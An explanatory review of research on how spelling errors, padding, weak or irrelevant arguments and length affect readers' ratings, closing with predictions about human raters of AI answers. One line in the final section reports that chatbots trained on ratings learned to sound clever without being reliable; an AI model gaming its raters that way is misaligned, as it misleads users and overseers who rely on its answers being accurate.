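Two spelling errors in a short text lower readers' ratings by about 6 or 7 points on a 100-point scale, and five lower them by about 14 to 19. Researchers measured this in two experiments, one on health advice and one on résumés, by adding errors to otherwise comparable texts. Graders also give lower marks to essays with spelling errors, even when told to judge only the content. Writers usually make these errors by accident, unlike their choices about length and headings.

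### Adding errors to a text

In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people in Britain to rate nine short posts about multiple sclerosis, written in the style of a health forum. Each post contained zero, two or five typing errors, such as "pisitive" and "cognitiv". Participants used a slider from "completely untrustworthy" to "completely trustworthy", and the instructions defined a trustworthy post as one they would be prepared to act on.

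In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) gave each of 445 people in Flanders who had recently hired staff one of eight job vacancies and three fictitious résumés from recent graduates. Each résumé had zero, two or five spelling errors, and the résumés also varied in other ways, such as whether the applicant had volunteered. The recruiters rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would invite each applicant to an interview.

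In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, Boland and Queen (2016) had 83 Americans read 12 emails answering an advertisement for a housemate. Some emails had two to four typing errors ("mkae" for "make"). Others had the same number of "grammos", real words used wrongly, such as "your" for "you're". Readers rated the writer on ten statements, including whether the person seemed intelligent, considerate and trustworthy.

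| What readers judged | Errors | Drop in rating | Drop as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of a health post | 2 typos | 5.9 out of 100 | 6% |
| Trustworthiness of a health post | 5 typos | 13.5 out of 100 | 14% |
| Intention to interview an applicant | 2 misspellings | 0.73 on a 0–10 scale | 7% |
| Intention to interview an applicant | 5 misspellings | 1.85 on a 0–10 scale | 19% |
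| Overall impression of a housemate | 3 typos | 0.47 on a 1–7 scale | 8% |
| Overall impression of a housemate | 3 grammos | 0.22 on a 1–7 scale | 4% |

Content mattered more than errors in the health posts. Differences in content separated the most and least trusted posts by 28.6 points, about twice the drop in trust caused by five typos. When the researchers asked another 30 people how they had decided, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, and only 20% mentioned things they already knew about the subject.

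Two errors lowered recruiters' ratings about as much as having volunteered raised them. Sterkens and colleagues describe their results as drops of 7.3 and 18.5 percentage points in the probability of an interview, but recruiters only rated their intentions and did not invite anyone. The study also left out recruiters who said that the applicants did not differ in their care with language, so it estimates the penalty among recruiters who noticed the errors. The average penalty over all recruiters is probably smaller.

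Witchel and colleagues found that each typo lowered the score by about three points, whether there were two or five. They take this as evidence against the idea that one mistake marks a writer as unreliable and further mistakes add little. But the average can't settle this, because it would also fall steadily if each reader applied an all-or-nothing rule, with some losing trust after one error and others only after four.

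### Essays that graders should mark on content

Researchers call the influence of handwriting, spelling and similar features on school marks a *presentation effect*. In *It Is More Than Just the Message*, Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) pooled experiments from 17 papers. In nearly all the experiments, researchers made two versions of the same student text that differed only in presentation, and teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors marked them.

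| Difference in presentation | Effects pooled | Average change in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors, compared with none | 5 | −0.38 |
| More grammar errors, compared with few or none | 5 | −0.56 |
| Poor handwriting, compared with good | 9 | −0.76 |
| Typed, compared with handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average spelling penalty moves an essay from the middle of the class to about the 35th percentile, and the average grammar penalty moves it to about the 29th. Most of the graders in the spelling studies, and those in three of the five grammar studies, were told to mark the quality of the content. Losing some marks for spelling would be fair in a test of writing, but not in a history exam.

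These averages come from few studies, several from the 1960s, and the penalties varied. One spelling study found no penalty, although 13% of the words were misspelled. The studies don't show how few errors are enough to lower a mark. The health posts suggest that two errors in under 100 words can affect readers' trust.

The same review offers some evidence on whether people can ignore a cue when told to, as many annotation guidelines require. Ordinary training in how to score essays did not remove presentation effects in any of the studies. In one study, Russell and Tao also explained the research on the bias to graders, had them practice on sample essays, and advised them to keep a mental count of errors and think about what was influencing them before giving a score. The effect was then close to zero (−0.03). This is only one study, but it suggests that simply telling raters to judge content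 may do less than showing them how errors affect their own scores.

### Why errors lower ratings

Errors might lower ratings by making a text harder to read. Boland and Queen suspect that this partly explains why typos lower ratings more than grammos do, since "mkae" looks strange while a misused "your" is a familiar word that readers can easily pass over. But ease of reading can't be the whole explanation. Graders gave typed essays lower marks than handwritten copies of the same essays, errors included, although type is easier to read. Graders in one study said they expected typed work to be more polished and gave handwritten work the benefit of the doubt. Errors may also be easier to spot in type.

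Readers could also take errors as a sign of carelessness or of low ability. Researchers can compare these explanations by testing typing slips, which suggest haste, against phonetic misspellings, which suggest that the writer doesn't know the word. In *Do Grammatical Errors in Social Media Posts Affect the Perception of Authors' Intelligence?*, a student project at Berkeley, Benge, Jiang and Fogarty (2021) showed social media posts to 265 people. Phonetic misspellings lowered the author's perceived intelligence by 1.14 points on a seven-point scale, and typing slips lowered it by 0.56.

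Boland and Queen describe an earlier experiment by Kreiner and colleagues that found a similar difference. Misspellings like "sentered" lowered ratings of writing ability more than ones like "cetnered" when a 210-word essay contained 12 of them, but not when it contained fewer. Grammos, like "sentered", suggest that a writer doesn't know something, yet they lowered ratings less than typos did in the housemate emails. Readers probably penalize signs of ignorance more heavily than typing slips, but only when they notice them.

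In 2005 Figueredo and Varnhagen tested whether readers hold writers responsible for errors that software could have caught. Undergraduates read an essay with no errors, with wrongly chosen homophones, or with misspellings that a spell checker would normally flag. They rated both the essay and its author's abilities lower when it contained these misspellings, and said they would be most likely to blame the writer, not the spell checker. Misspellings of this kind may lower ratings more because they show negligence, but they are also easier to see.

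Recruiters seem to infer both carelessness and low ability from errors. In the résumé experiment, five errors lowered ratings of conscientiousness by 1.07 points out of 10, mental ability by 1.00 and interpersonal skills by 0.75. Lower perceived mental ability statistically accounted for about 32% of the drop in interview ratings, and conscientiousness and interpersonal skills for 12% each. These relationships may not be causal, because the researchers did not randomly assign the impressions. Recruiters also gave their impressions just after deciding about the interview, so some may have been justifying that decision.

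The penalty for five errors was about a point smaller when the job required a university degree, which fits the ability explanation particularly well. Sterkens and colleagues suggest that the degree had already shown the recruiter that the applicant was intelligent. If recruiters were treating the résumé as a writing sample, the penalty should have been larger for jobs that involve a lot of writing. There was some sign of this with five errors (about half a point, $p$ = 0.06) but none with two.

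Errors may also mark the writer as belonging to a group, such as people writing in a second language. The most direct test would be to tell some readers that the writer is using a second language and see whether the penalty shrinks. The available evidence shows only that the same errors can bring a larger penalty for some groups. Sterkens and colleagues found that the penalty for five errors was about 0.7 points larger for women than for men, a borderline result. They also describe an American study by Shore and colleagues in which, among applicants whose profiles contained errors, non-white applicants received lower salary offers than white applicants.

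### When readers forgive errors

Some readers seem to penalize errors much less than others. Martin-Lacroux and Lacroux, whose work Sterkens and colleagues review, had 536 French recruiters judge job applications with and without errors. Only recruiters who could spell well penalized the errors. Similarly, in an experiment in the essay review, graders with neat handwriting gave lower marks for poor handwriting, but graders with messy handwriting did not. Readers may not notice flaws they share, or they may be more lenient about them.

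Among the housemate readers, introverts reacted more strongly than extraverts to both kinds of error. Less agreeable readers were harsher about grammos, and more conscientious and less open readers were harsher about typos. Age, education and time spent reading for pleasure made no clear difference. The personality differences were small, and the researchers tested many combinations on only 83 people, so these findings need replication.

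Other information about the writer can reduce the penalty for errors. Five errors lowered the scores of applicants who had volunteered by about 0.8 points less than those of applicants who listed no hobbies. In an article for general readers, *Why grammar mistakes in a short email could make some people judge you*, Boland and Queen suggest that errors mattered in their study mainly because readers knew nothing else about the writer, so readers probably penalize a colleague's typo less than a stranger's.

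### Correcting the résumés of real job seekers

These experiments don't show whether readers are right to penalize errors. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) comes closer, with a field experiment on a large online job market. Of the 480,948 people who began to register between June 8 and July 14, 2021, a random half got software that underlined errors in their profile, which serves as a résumé, and suggested corrections and clearer wording. The software could not write text for them. The main analysis covers the 194,700 who completed a profile and passed the website's checks.

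In their first month, 3.34% of people with the software found work, compared with 3.09% of those without it, an increase of 8% (margin of error 3% to 13%). People with the software did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, but those who were hired earned an average of $19.01 an hour, compared with $17.25 for those hired without it. Wiles and colleagues think pay was higher because employers chose different workers, not because the same workers negotiated better pay.

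The researchers contrast two reasons employers might prefer a well-written résumé. The *signaling view* is that good writing is a sign of ability, so software that improves everyone's writing should lead employers to hire worse workers and be disappointed. The *clarity view* is that good writing helps employers see a person's actual skills and experience. Employers rated the workers they hired at 8.56 out of 10 in the group with the software and 8.63 in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers in both groups were also about equally likely to hire the same person again. The researchers conclude that the evidence favors the clarity view.

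The ratings are a weaker test than they appear, because most of the people hired in the software group would have found work anyway. For every 100 people hired without the software, there were 108 with it. If the other 100 were as good as before, the average rating of the 8 extra people was

$$\frac{1.08 \times 8.556 - 8.633}{0.08} \approx 7.6$$

That is one point lower than the rest. The margin of error runs from about three points worse to one point better, so the extra workers may have been just as good or noticeably worse. Wiles and colleagues calculate that it would be surprising if they were worse by a standard deviation, which is 2.4 points. In the version published in 2025, Wiles and colleagues are more cautious about the signaling view and call writing "an imperfect signal of ability".

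It is also unclear how much of the effect on hiring came from fewer errors. The software reduced errors by only 5%. In data from before the experiment, each additional error was associated with 1.4% fewer hires, so an 8% gain would correspond to nearly six fewer errors per résumé. Résumés averaged about 70 words, so a 5% reduction can't have removed that many. The software's advice on word choice and style may have mattered more, or the true effect on hiring may be smaller than 8%.

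### Does flawless text still say anything about the writer?

All the experiments above predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Chatbots now correct spelling and grammar for free, which should make flawless text less informative and could make errors more damaging. To see why, suppose half of all writers are careful and half are careless.

| Who sends error-free text | Chance that the writer of an error-free text is careful | Chance that the writer of a text with errors is careful |
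|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 careful writers, 20 of 100 careless ones | 75% | 33% |
| 98 of 100 careful writers, 80 of 100 careless ones | 55% | 9% |
| 85 of 100 careful writers, 80 of 100 careless ones | 52% | 43% |

The first row represents a time when correcting a text took effort. The second row represents a time when nearly everyone uses a free tool, so readers can learn little about a writer from error-free text, while an error suggests that the writer didn't bother to use the tool. Figueredo and Varnhagen's participants already reasoned this way about spell checkers in 2005.

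In the third row, 15 of the 100 careful writers make errors because they prefer to write without AI. An error is then weak evidence about care, but it may suggest that a person wrote the text. Readers who dislike AI writing might rate the text higher because of it. The admissions officers who gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written had a motive to favor errors in this way, but that study did not test whether typos reduced their suspicion. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same text with and without two typos, then asking whether a person or an AI wrote it and how good it is.

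Even if readers come to treat errors as a sign of a human author, the sign would be easy to fake, because anyone can ask a chatbot to add typos.

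## When does adding more make the judgment worse?

Adding weaker points to a strong case can make it less persuasive. In several experiments, people valued a good offer less once it came with a small extra, and found a short list of strong reasons more persuasive than the same list with weaker reasons added. This seems to conflict with evidence that more arguments persuade and that padding raises ratings, but much of the conflict disappears if readers average the quality of what they see, starting from a neutral impression. Some larger studies have found less harm from weak or irrelevant additions, or none, and people who see both versions tend to prefer the one with the extra.

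### The averaging formula

Psychologists who study how people combine several pieces of information into one impression often use this formula:

$$R = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum w_i s_i}{w_0 + \sum w_i}$$

Here $R$ is the overall judgment, $s_i$ is the value of item $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives it. The term $s_0$ is the person's impression before seeing any items, and $w_0$ is its weight.

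Suppose a reader rates texts from 0 to 10, starts at a neutral 5 and gives everything equal weight.

| Points in the text | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three worth 9 | (5 + 27) / 4 | 8.0 |
| Four worth 9 | (5 + 36) / 5 | 8.2 |
| Three worth 9 and one worth 5 | (5 + 27 + 5) / 5 | 7.4 |

If readers average a text's points with a neutral starting impression, a fourth strong point raises the rating by reducing the weight of that impression, while a mediocre fourth point lowers the rating. Averaging therefore produces both "more is better" and "less is better" effects.

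A new point raises the rating only if it is worth more than the current rating, so the same addition can help a thin text and hurt a strong one. A text with a single point worth 9 gets a 7.0, and adding a point worth 7.5 raises that to about 7.2. Adding the same point to a text with three points worth 9 lowers its rating from 8.0 to 7.9. If readers added up the points instead of averaging them, any point better than neutral would raise the rating.

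In Levin's (1974) *Averaging processes in ratings and choices based on numerical information*, people judged grocery stores from samples of their prices. Adding neutral prices to favorable or unfavorable ones made the ratings less extreme. Adding further favorable prices to a favorable set made the ratings more extreme, which a plain average without a starting impression can't explain.

The starting impression also makes the formula hard to test. Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010) point out in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model* that an experiment combining three levels of one feature with three levels of another produces nine average ratings, but the formula has 14 unknowns. To estimate the unknowns, researchers need extra conditions, such as ratings of each feature alone.

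A model with equal weights is also too simple. In *Morality Judgments* (1972), Birnbaum asked people to rate pairs of bad acts, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbor's dog. The ratings depended on the average badness of the two acts and on how far apart they were. A common explanation for such patterns is that people give the worse item more weight. If the mediocre fourth point in the table counted double, the rating would fall to 7.0 instead of 7.4.

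### The presenter's paradox

If readers judge a text by the average strength of its points, writers should leave out their weaker ones, but people who prepare a presentation usually include them. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) named this mismatch the presenter's paradox and reported seven studies of it.

In the first study, 42 people said how much they would pay for an iPod Touch as a gift. Those offered the iPod with a cover would pay $242 on average, and those offered the same package plus one free song download would pay $177. Another 12 people imagined putting the package together and wanting it to seem valuable, and 11 of them included the song.

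In the other studies, students would pay $109 a night for a hotel that advertised a five-star pool, but only $92 if it also advertised a three-star restaurant. Students found a $750 fine for littering more severe than the same fine plus two hours of community service, though 25 of 29 government employees recommended the combination. A $1,750 scholarship seemed more generous without an additional $15 for textbooks.

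The littering and scholarship results are the hardest to explain as reasonable inferences. A three-star restaurant may be a sign of the quality of the rest of the hotel, but adding $15 for books doesn't reduce a $1,750 scholarship.

The published effects are probably too large, as with Oppenheimer's experiments on long words. Six of the studies compared ratings of the offer with and without the extra. All six found that the extra lowered ratings significantly, but four of the $p$ values were between 0.02 and 0.04. If each study had had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about three-quarters of the significant results should have had $p$ values below 0.01. In the iPod study, the observed difference had to be at least about $d = 0.62$ to be significant, and it was 0.67.

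### Ten reasons or two

Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) tested in *"Top 10" reasons* whether the paradox also applies to arguments. A hotel's features all describe the same hotel, but reasons can be independent of each other. For example, whether smoking makes a car smell has no bearing on whether it causes cancer.

Researchers cut lists of reasons from real public campaigns to the strongest few. In one study, 34 smokers read either ten reasons to quit from the US National Institutes of Health or only the two strongest. Those who read two reasons rated the consequences of smoking as more severe (6.39 against 4.80 out of 7) and felt more inclined to quit (5.36 against 3.90). In another, 107 students were more likely to say they would vote after reading three reasons than after reading ten (6.25 against 5.54).

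The largest study, in which 223 people judged an advertisement for the University of Michigan, had the smallest effect. The advertisement scored 4.48 for persuasiveness with only the best reason and 4.01 with all ten, the last of which was the number of coffee houses. The difference is a $d$ of about 0.3, compared with about 0.9 for the smokers. In a separate group of Michigan students, 83% would have advertised all ten.

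The marketing firm Speero later repeated one test from each paper with much larger samples. It ran the tests through CXL Institute and published the results on an undated page of its own website, not in a journal. The table compares its results with the originals. A negative $d$ means the longer version scored lower.

| Test | People judging | Effect of the weaker additions ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| iPod with a free song, original | 42 | −0.7 |
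| iPod with a free song, Speero | 596 | −0.1 |
| Severity of smoking's consequences, original | 34 | −0.9 |
| Seriousness of smoking's consequences, Speero | 598 | −0.2 |
| Riskiness of smoking, Speero | 587 | +0.5 |

The free song lowered the price people would pay by $11 instead of $65, and the difference was not significant ($p$ = 0.17). Speero compared three reasons with ten and did not limit the smoking test to smokers, so that test was not an exact repeat. The risk result also needs caution, because Speero's reported averages and spreads imply a much smaller $p$ value than the 0.03 it gives.

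Speero also tested six other products, and five showed a weak tendency in the predicted direction. The exception was a camera, which people valued about $50 more when it came with a spare battery. The battery is useful to anyone who buys the camera, and the advertisement pictured it.

### Judging one option or two

In the original studies, the people assembling the offer saw both versions, while the people evaluating it saw only one. *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (Krüger, Mata and Ihmels, 2014) separated the effects of role and the number of versions seen in three experiments. In both roles, people who saw both versions preferred the one with the extra, while people who saw only one version valued it about the same with or without the extra.

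Presenters may therefore choose the extra because they see both options, and the only difference between them gets most of the attention. They may not be especially bad at imagining how others will react. People who saw only one version were nearly indifferent to the extra, which is closer to Speero's weak results than to the large drops in the original studies.

Christopher Hsee had described a similar reversal in 1998, which he called the *less-is-better effect*. In one experiment, people said what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set was small and intact, and the other contained the same pieces plus some more, several of which were broken. Among people who saw only one set, those who saw the small one offered more. People who saw both offered slightly more for the large one, which makes sense because they could throw away the broken pieces and still have more intact ones.

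Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people don't know whether 24 pieces is a lot for a dinner set, but they do know that broken plates are bad. Someone who sees only one set therefore relies on its condition, while someone who sees both can also compare the number of pieces. The Many Labs 2 project reproduced another of Hsee's results, in which people judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat that cost slightly more.

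Side-by-side comparison corrects the mistake in the dinnerware example because the extra pieces have some value and do no harm. Added paragraphs in a text, however, take time to read, and the reader may act on bad advice in them. Comparing two versions of a text side by side, as annotators do with two answers, makes it obvious that one has an additional point, but not whether that point is correct.

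### Irrelevant information

The *dilution effect* occurs when adding irrelevant information to relevant information weakens a judgment, such as mentioning how many plants a student owns when someone is predicting their grades. It differs from the presenter's paradox, in which the added information is relevant but less impressive, such as better-smelling clothes as a benefit of quitting smoking.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the effect in 1981. People who learned only that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about the student's grades. When they also learned facts such as the number of plants the student kept, their predictions moved toward the average.

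An irrelevant fact should have a weight of zero in the averaging formula and leave the judgment unchanged. If people give it some weight and a neutral value, it dilutes the judgment, as the mediocre fourth point does in the first table.

### Dilution in people who expect to explain themselves

Pressure to justify a judgment often makes people think more carefully. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested whether it would also prevent dilution. They asked 160 students to predict the grades of a student named Robert. Half expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview afterward. Some read only how many hours Robert studied, and others also read details such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had rated each of these details useless for predicting grades.

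The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, the typical grade at the university.

| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Did not expect an interview | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Expected an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The students who expected to explain themselves were more affected by the irrelevant details. If the details had a neutral value, the averaging formula implies that students who expected no interview gave them about 0.8 times as much weight as the study hours and the starting impression together. Those who expected an interview gave them about 4.6 times as much.

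Caution alone does not explain these students' moderate predictions, because they made more extreme predictions than the other students when the extra information was relevant, such as that Robert enjoyed intellectual activities. Their written thoughts show that they worked hard to find meaning in the details. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness meant he was superficial, and another took his occasional sports as a sign of energy. A second task, in which students judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, gave similar results.

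Extra effort therefore may not help people ignore what doesn't matter. But each cell of the table contains only 20 students, and a larger study has since failed to find the basic effect the experiment depends on.

### Why irrelevant details might matter

Nisbett and colleagues thought that people judge how closely a person matches a typical member of a category. A student who studies three hours a week resembles a typical student with poor grades, but irrelevant details about plants and tennis make the student seem less typical. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, supported a version of this idea, finding that irrelevant details could weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical the details were of the category.

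Another explanation comes from the rules of conversation. People usually mention things because they matter, so a listener who hears about Robert's tennis may assume that it has something to do with his grades. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), researchers gave people favorable or unfavorable information about a product. Adding irrelevant information weakened its influence on their judgments, but not when the experiment gave them reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Under this account, dilution happens partly because people trust the speaker, so a reader who assumes that every paragraph is there for a reason will give some weight to an irrelevant one.

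Dilution can make a judgment more accurate. In most experiments the correct answer is unknown, so researchers can tell that a prediction changed but not whether it improved. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, used simple visual evidence whose true strength they could calculate. People judged the mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence accurately, but they overestimated the relevant evidence when they saw it alone. The researchers attribute this to guesses about the missing information.

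### Does dilution replicate?

Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grade-prediction task in a preregistered study of 796 people. They used a range of irrelevant details, so that the result would not depend on a few particular ones, and found no evidence of dilution. This is the strongest test of the original claim because it used the same kind of judgment with a much larger sample.

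By contrast, moral judgments of good and bad people were less extreme when the descriptions included irrelevant information, according to *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025), which reports four studies with 2,535 people in all. The effect was more robust for bad people. The researchers also tested whether the details merely made bad people seem more human, and concluded that they did not.

Sample size can't explain the difference, since both projects were large. Perhaps hours of study lead to a fairly definite prediction of grades, while judgments of how bad a person is are vaguer and more easily influenced by other details. Neither project tested this. For now, dilution seems to depend heavily on the type of judgment, so an irrelevant paragraph won't necessarily weaken a text.

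### When do readers count, and when do they average?

Whether adding more makes a judgment worse seems to depend partly on the question the reader is answering. In an experiment in *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, people rated the economic status of sets of incomes. They gave higher ratings to sets with a higher total when the incomes belonged to one person or family, and to sets with a higher average when the incomes belonged to different members of a group. This makes sense because a family can pool its money.

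Readers can also judge how much a text contains or how good it is. Padding a peer review raised ratings of its coverage much more than ratings of the reviewer's understanding. Speero's smoking test fits this distinction. Ten reasons made smoking seem riskier, perhaps because each illness is another way to come to harm, but made the consequences seem less serious.

The reader's goal has a similar effect. Weaver and colleagues told some students to form a general impression of the scholarship and others to memorize its parts. Among those forming an impression, adding the $15 for textbooks lowered expected happiness from 6.00 to 4.85 out of 7. Among those memorizing, expected happiness was 6.44 without the money and 6.69 with it. The researchers think that memorizing made people treat each part separately. The four groups had only about 45 students in total, so the result is suggestive at best.

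The effect of a longer list depends on readers' motivation to think, which fits the 1984 experiment on three and nine arguments. Weaver, Hock and Garcia gave 54 students who wanted to be fit either three strong reasons to exercise or ten of mixed strength. Students high in need for cognition were less likely to plan on exercising after the longer list (3.66 against 4.99). Those low in it were slightly more likely to do so (4.62 against 4.21), but that difference could be due to chance.

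The averaging formula can produce the whole 1984 pattern if involved and uninvolved readers differ only in the values they assign to the arguments. Suppose an involved reader gives strong arguments a 9 and weak ones a 3, while an uninvolved reader gives every argument a 7 without looking closely.

| Reader and arguments | Three arguments | Nine arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Involved, strong | 8.0 | 8.6 |
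| Involved, weak | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Uninvolved, strong or weak | 6.5 | 6.8 |

More arguments help except when a careful reader sees that they are bad. So the uninvolved students may have been averaging the arguments like everyone else rather than counting them, but without telling good ones from bad.

The effect of adding arguments also depends on how weak they are. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch reported four experiments in which people read one strong argument alone or with several others. In the clearest one, 123 young adults read a hospital group's post promoting an annual health check. The strong argument was that the check can detect heart disease early. On a five-point scale, support averaged 3.56 with that argument alone. Adding three moderately good arguments, such as advice on diet, raised it to 4.07. Adding three poor ones, such as the chance to get out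 of one's daily routine, lowered it to 3.11.

The drop is evidence that readers don't simply count arguments. Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose topics that mattered little to their readers, who would therefore be expected to count arguments. Perhaps the bad reasons were so obviously bad that readers noticed without thinking hard.

Averaging doesn't easily explain the rise in support. Readers in a pretest had rated the moderate arguments between 3.16 and 3.47 out of 5. If those ratings are the values being averaged, each argument was below the existing 3.56 and should have lowered support. This is only a rough test, because argument strength and support for a proposal are measured on different scales, but it suggests that relevant and reasonably good points do add up.

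The formula also predicts that the same addition will help a mediocre text and hurt an excellent one. This may be why padding raised the ratings of peer reviews. The short reviews had middling ratings, so the added material did not have to seem very good to raise them. Irrelevant neuroscience likewise helped bad explanations more than good ones. Connelly, Ketchen and Zhou (2023), in an article also called *The Presenter's Paradox*, warn researchers that extra tables, analyses and citations can weaken a journal submission. They don't test this, but their advice concerns papers with a strong core, where the formula also predicts harm.

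*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that people who give many arguments seem both more expert and more intent on persuading. Readers who notice this intent may become suspicious, even if every argument is good. That reaction should be strongest when the writer has something to sell, and weaker when the reader has asked for all the reasons.

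## What does this research predict about people who rate AI answers?

The experiments suggest that people who rate AI answers will often rely on cues such as length, because they have little at stake in the question and may know little about the topic. But raters also see two answers side by side and have instructions to evaluate them, which should make them more careful. The research predicts when length, ease of reading and extra points should sway raters, not that they will simply pick the longer answer. The theories disagree on some of these predictions.

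### How rating work compares with the experiments

No experiment on persuasion or fluency reproduced all the conditions of rating work, but most of the conditions have a close match.

| Feature of rating work | Expected effect | What happened in similar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The question rarely affects the rater | More reliance on cues | Students with nothing at stake responded to the number of arguments, not their quality |
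| The topic is often unfamiliar | More reliance on cues | Wordier arguments swayed students who could recall little about the topic |
| Two answers appear side by side | Mixed | Comparison helped readers spot bad explanations, but also drew attention to extras |
| No author to assess | Mixed | Readers often relied on the speaker, so without one they may rely more on the text's own cues |
| Instructions to evaluate | More scrutiny | People solved more trick questions when told to reflect |

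The way raters are paid can discourage careful reading. In one 2025 experiment, online workers got $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so finishing in 10 minutes instead of 15 raised their hourly pay from $12 to $18. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour. More than half of those whose employers set an expected time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Both organizations campaign on these issues, so the sample may lean toward dissatisfied workers.

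Some companies want raters to judge topics they don't know. Google's contractors once had instructions to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. According to Android Authority, new guidelines told them to stop skipping these prompts and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

Other raters are much more like the knowledgeable, involved readers in the experiments. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) made 1,530 comparisons of legal work and could skip tasks outside their field. A Chinese-language feature by 科技迷M (2026), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, reports that AI companies also pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, partly because chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without being reliable.

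Some instructions for raters include style as a criterion. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize the request, then rate and critique several answers. Under their guide, answers should be accurate and helpful, and written in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Contractors are therefore following the guide when they reward clear writing, but not when they take clarity as evidence of accuracy.

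The predictions also depend on a person doing the rating. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report that some OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

### How raters read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 online workers read while choosing the more helpful of two AI answers. They blurred the text, and workers revealed words by moving the mouse over them. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the answers averaged about 135 words.

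Participants often decided before they finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly toward the end. They reread something in 54% of trials. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Rereading the answer they preferred might expose a fault in it, but would not show them a merit they had missed at the end of the other answer.

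A rater who stops reading two-thirds of the way through an answer misses any error in the last third but can still see how long the answer is. Extra material can therefore influence the rater's choice even if the rater doesn't read it.

Agreement between participants was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of participants who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). This doesn't show that skimming is harmless, because people who rely on the same cue will also agree with each other.

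The mouse made reading slower and less natural, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, so raters may skip more of a very long answer. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators who compared answers to coding questions said they sometimes skimmed especially long ones and relied on heuristics. But in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent an average of 419 seconds on each choice between two long answers to a deliberately hard question.

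### Checking an AI's suggestions

Some raters check an AI's work instead of comparing answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures on company greenhouse gas emissions. Participants believed that an AI had taken the figures from company reports, but the researchers had written them and planted errors.

Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people judged the other seven, though the researchers had expected first impressions to matter. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants didn't help.

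Knowledge made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. People who were skeptical of AI also caught more errors. The experiment suggests that extra care can't fully replace knowledge, but it is only indirect evidence about choosing between two pieces of prose, because each figure was either right or wrong.

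### Prediction 1: Length counts for more when the rater knows little

This prediction comes from Wood and colleagues, who found that wordier messages persuaded mainly the students who could recall little about the topic. Kallgren and Wood explain in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of attitude-behavior consistency* (1986) that such people have few beliefs of their own to draw on, so they rely on whatever cues are available.

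Researchers could test this prediction by showing experts and laypeople the same answer with and without padding. The padding must be useless to both groups, because a definition that an expert doesn't need may help a beginner. If experts picked the padded version as often as laypeople did, the prediction would be wrong. The study would have to be fairly large, because reliably detecting a difference between 65% and 55% takes about 370 independent judgments from each group. The 1985 experiment had about 20 students per condition in each knowledge group.

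The question raters are asked may also matter. The wordier speaker impressed mainly the best-informed students, so experts might ignore length when asked which answer is correct but be influenced by it when asked which model seems more knowledgeable.

### Prediction 2: A long answer does best when it is also easy to read

Raters who judge by length and raters who judge by ease of reading often prefer different answers, since a long text usually takes more work to read. A long answer written in plain sentences with a clear layout appeals to both.

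Researchers could test this by writing the same content at two lengths, with a plain and a dense version of each. The long, plain version should win most often. If raters who know little about the topic preferred the short, plain version, length would not have the effect that the persuasion research implies. If dense answers did as well as plain ones, ease of reading would not matter.

When raters compare a short, plain answer with a long, dense one, fluency theory predicts that they will prefer the short one, while the rule that length implies strength predicts that they will prefer the long one. Hurried raters seem more likely to prefer the long answer, because they can see length at a glance but must read to notice difficult wording. The experimental evidence for length is also somewhat stronger, since padding clearly raised the ratings of peer reviews, while the effects of clear print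 were small or failed to replicate.

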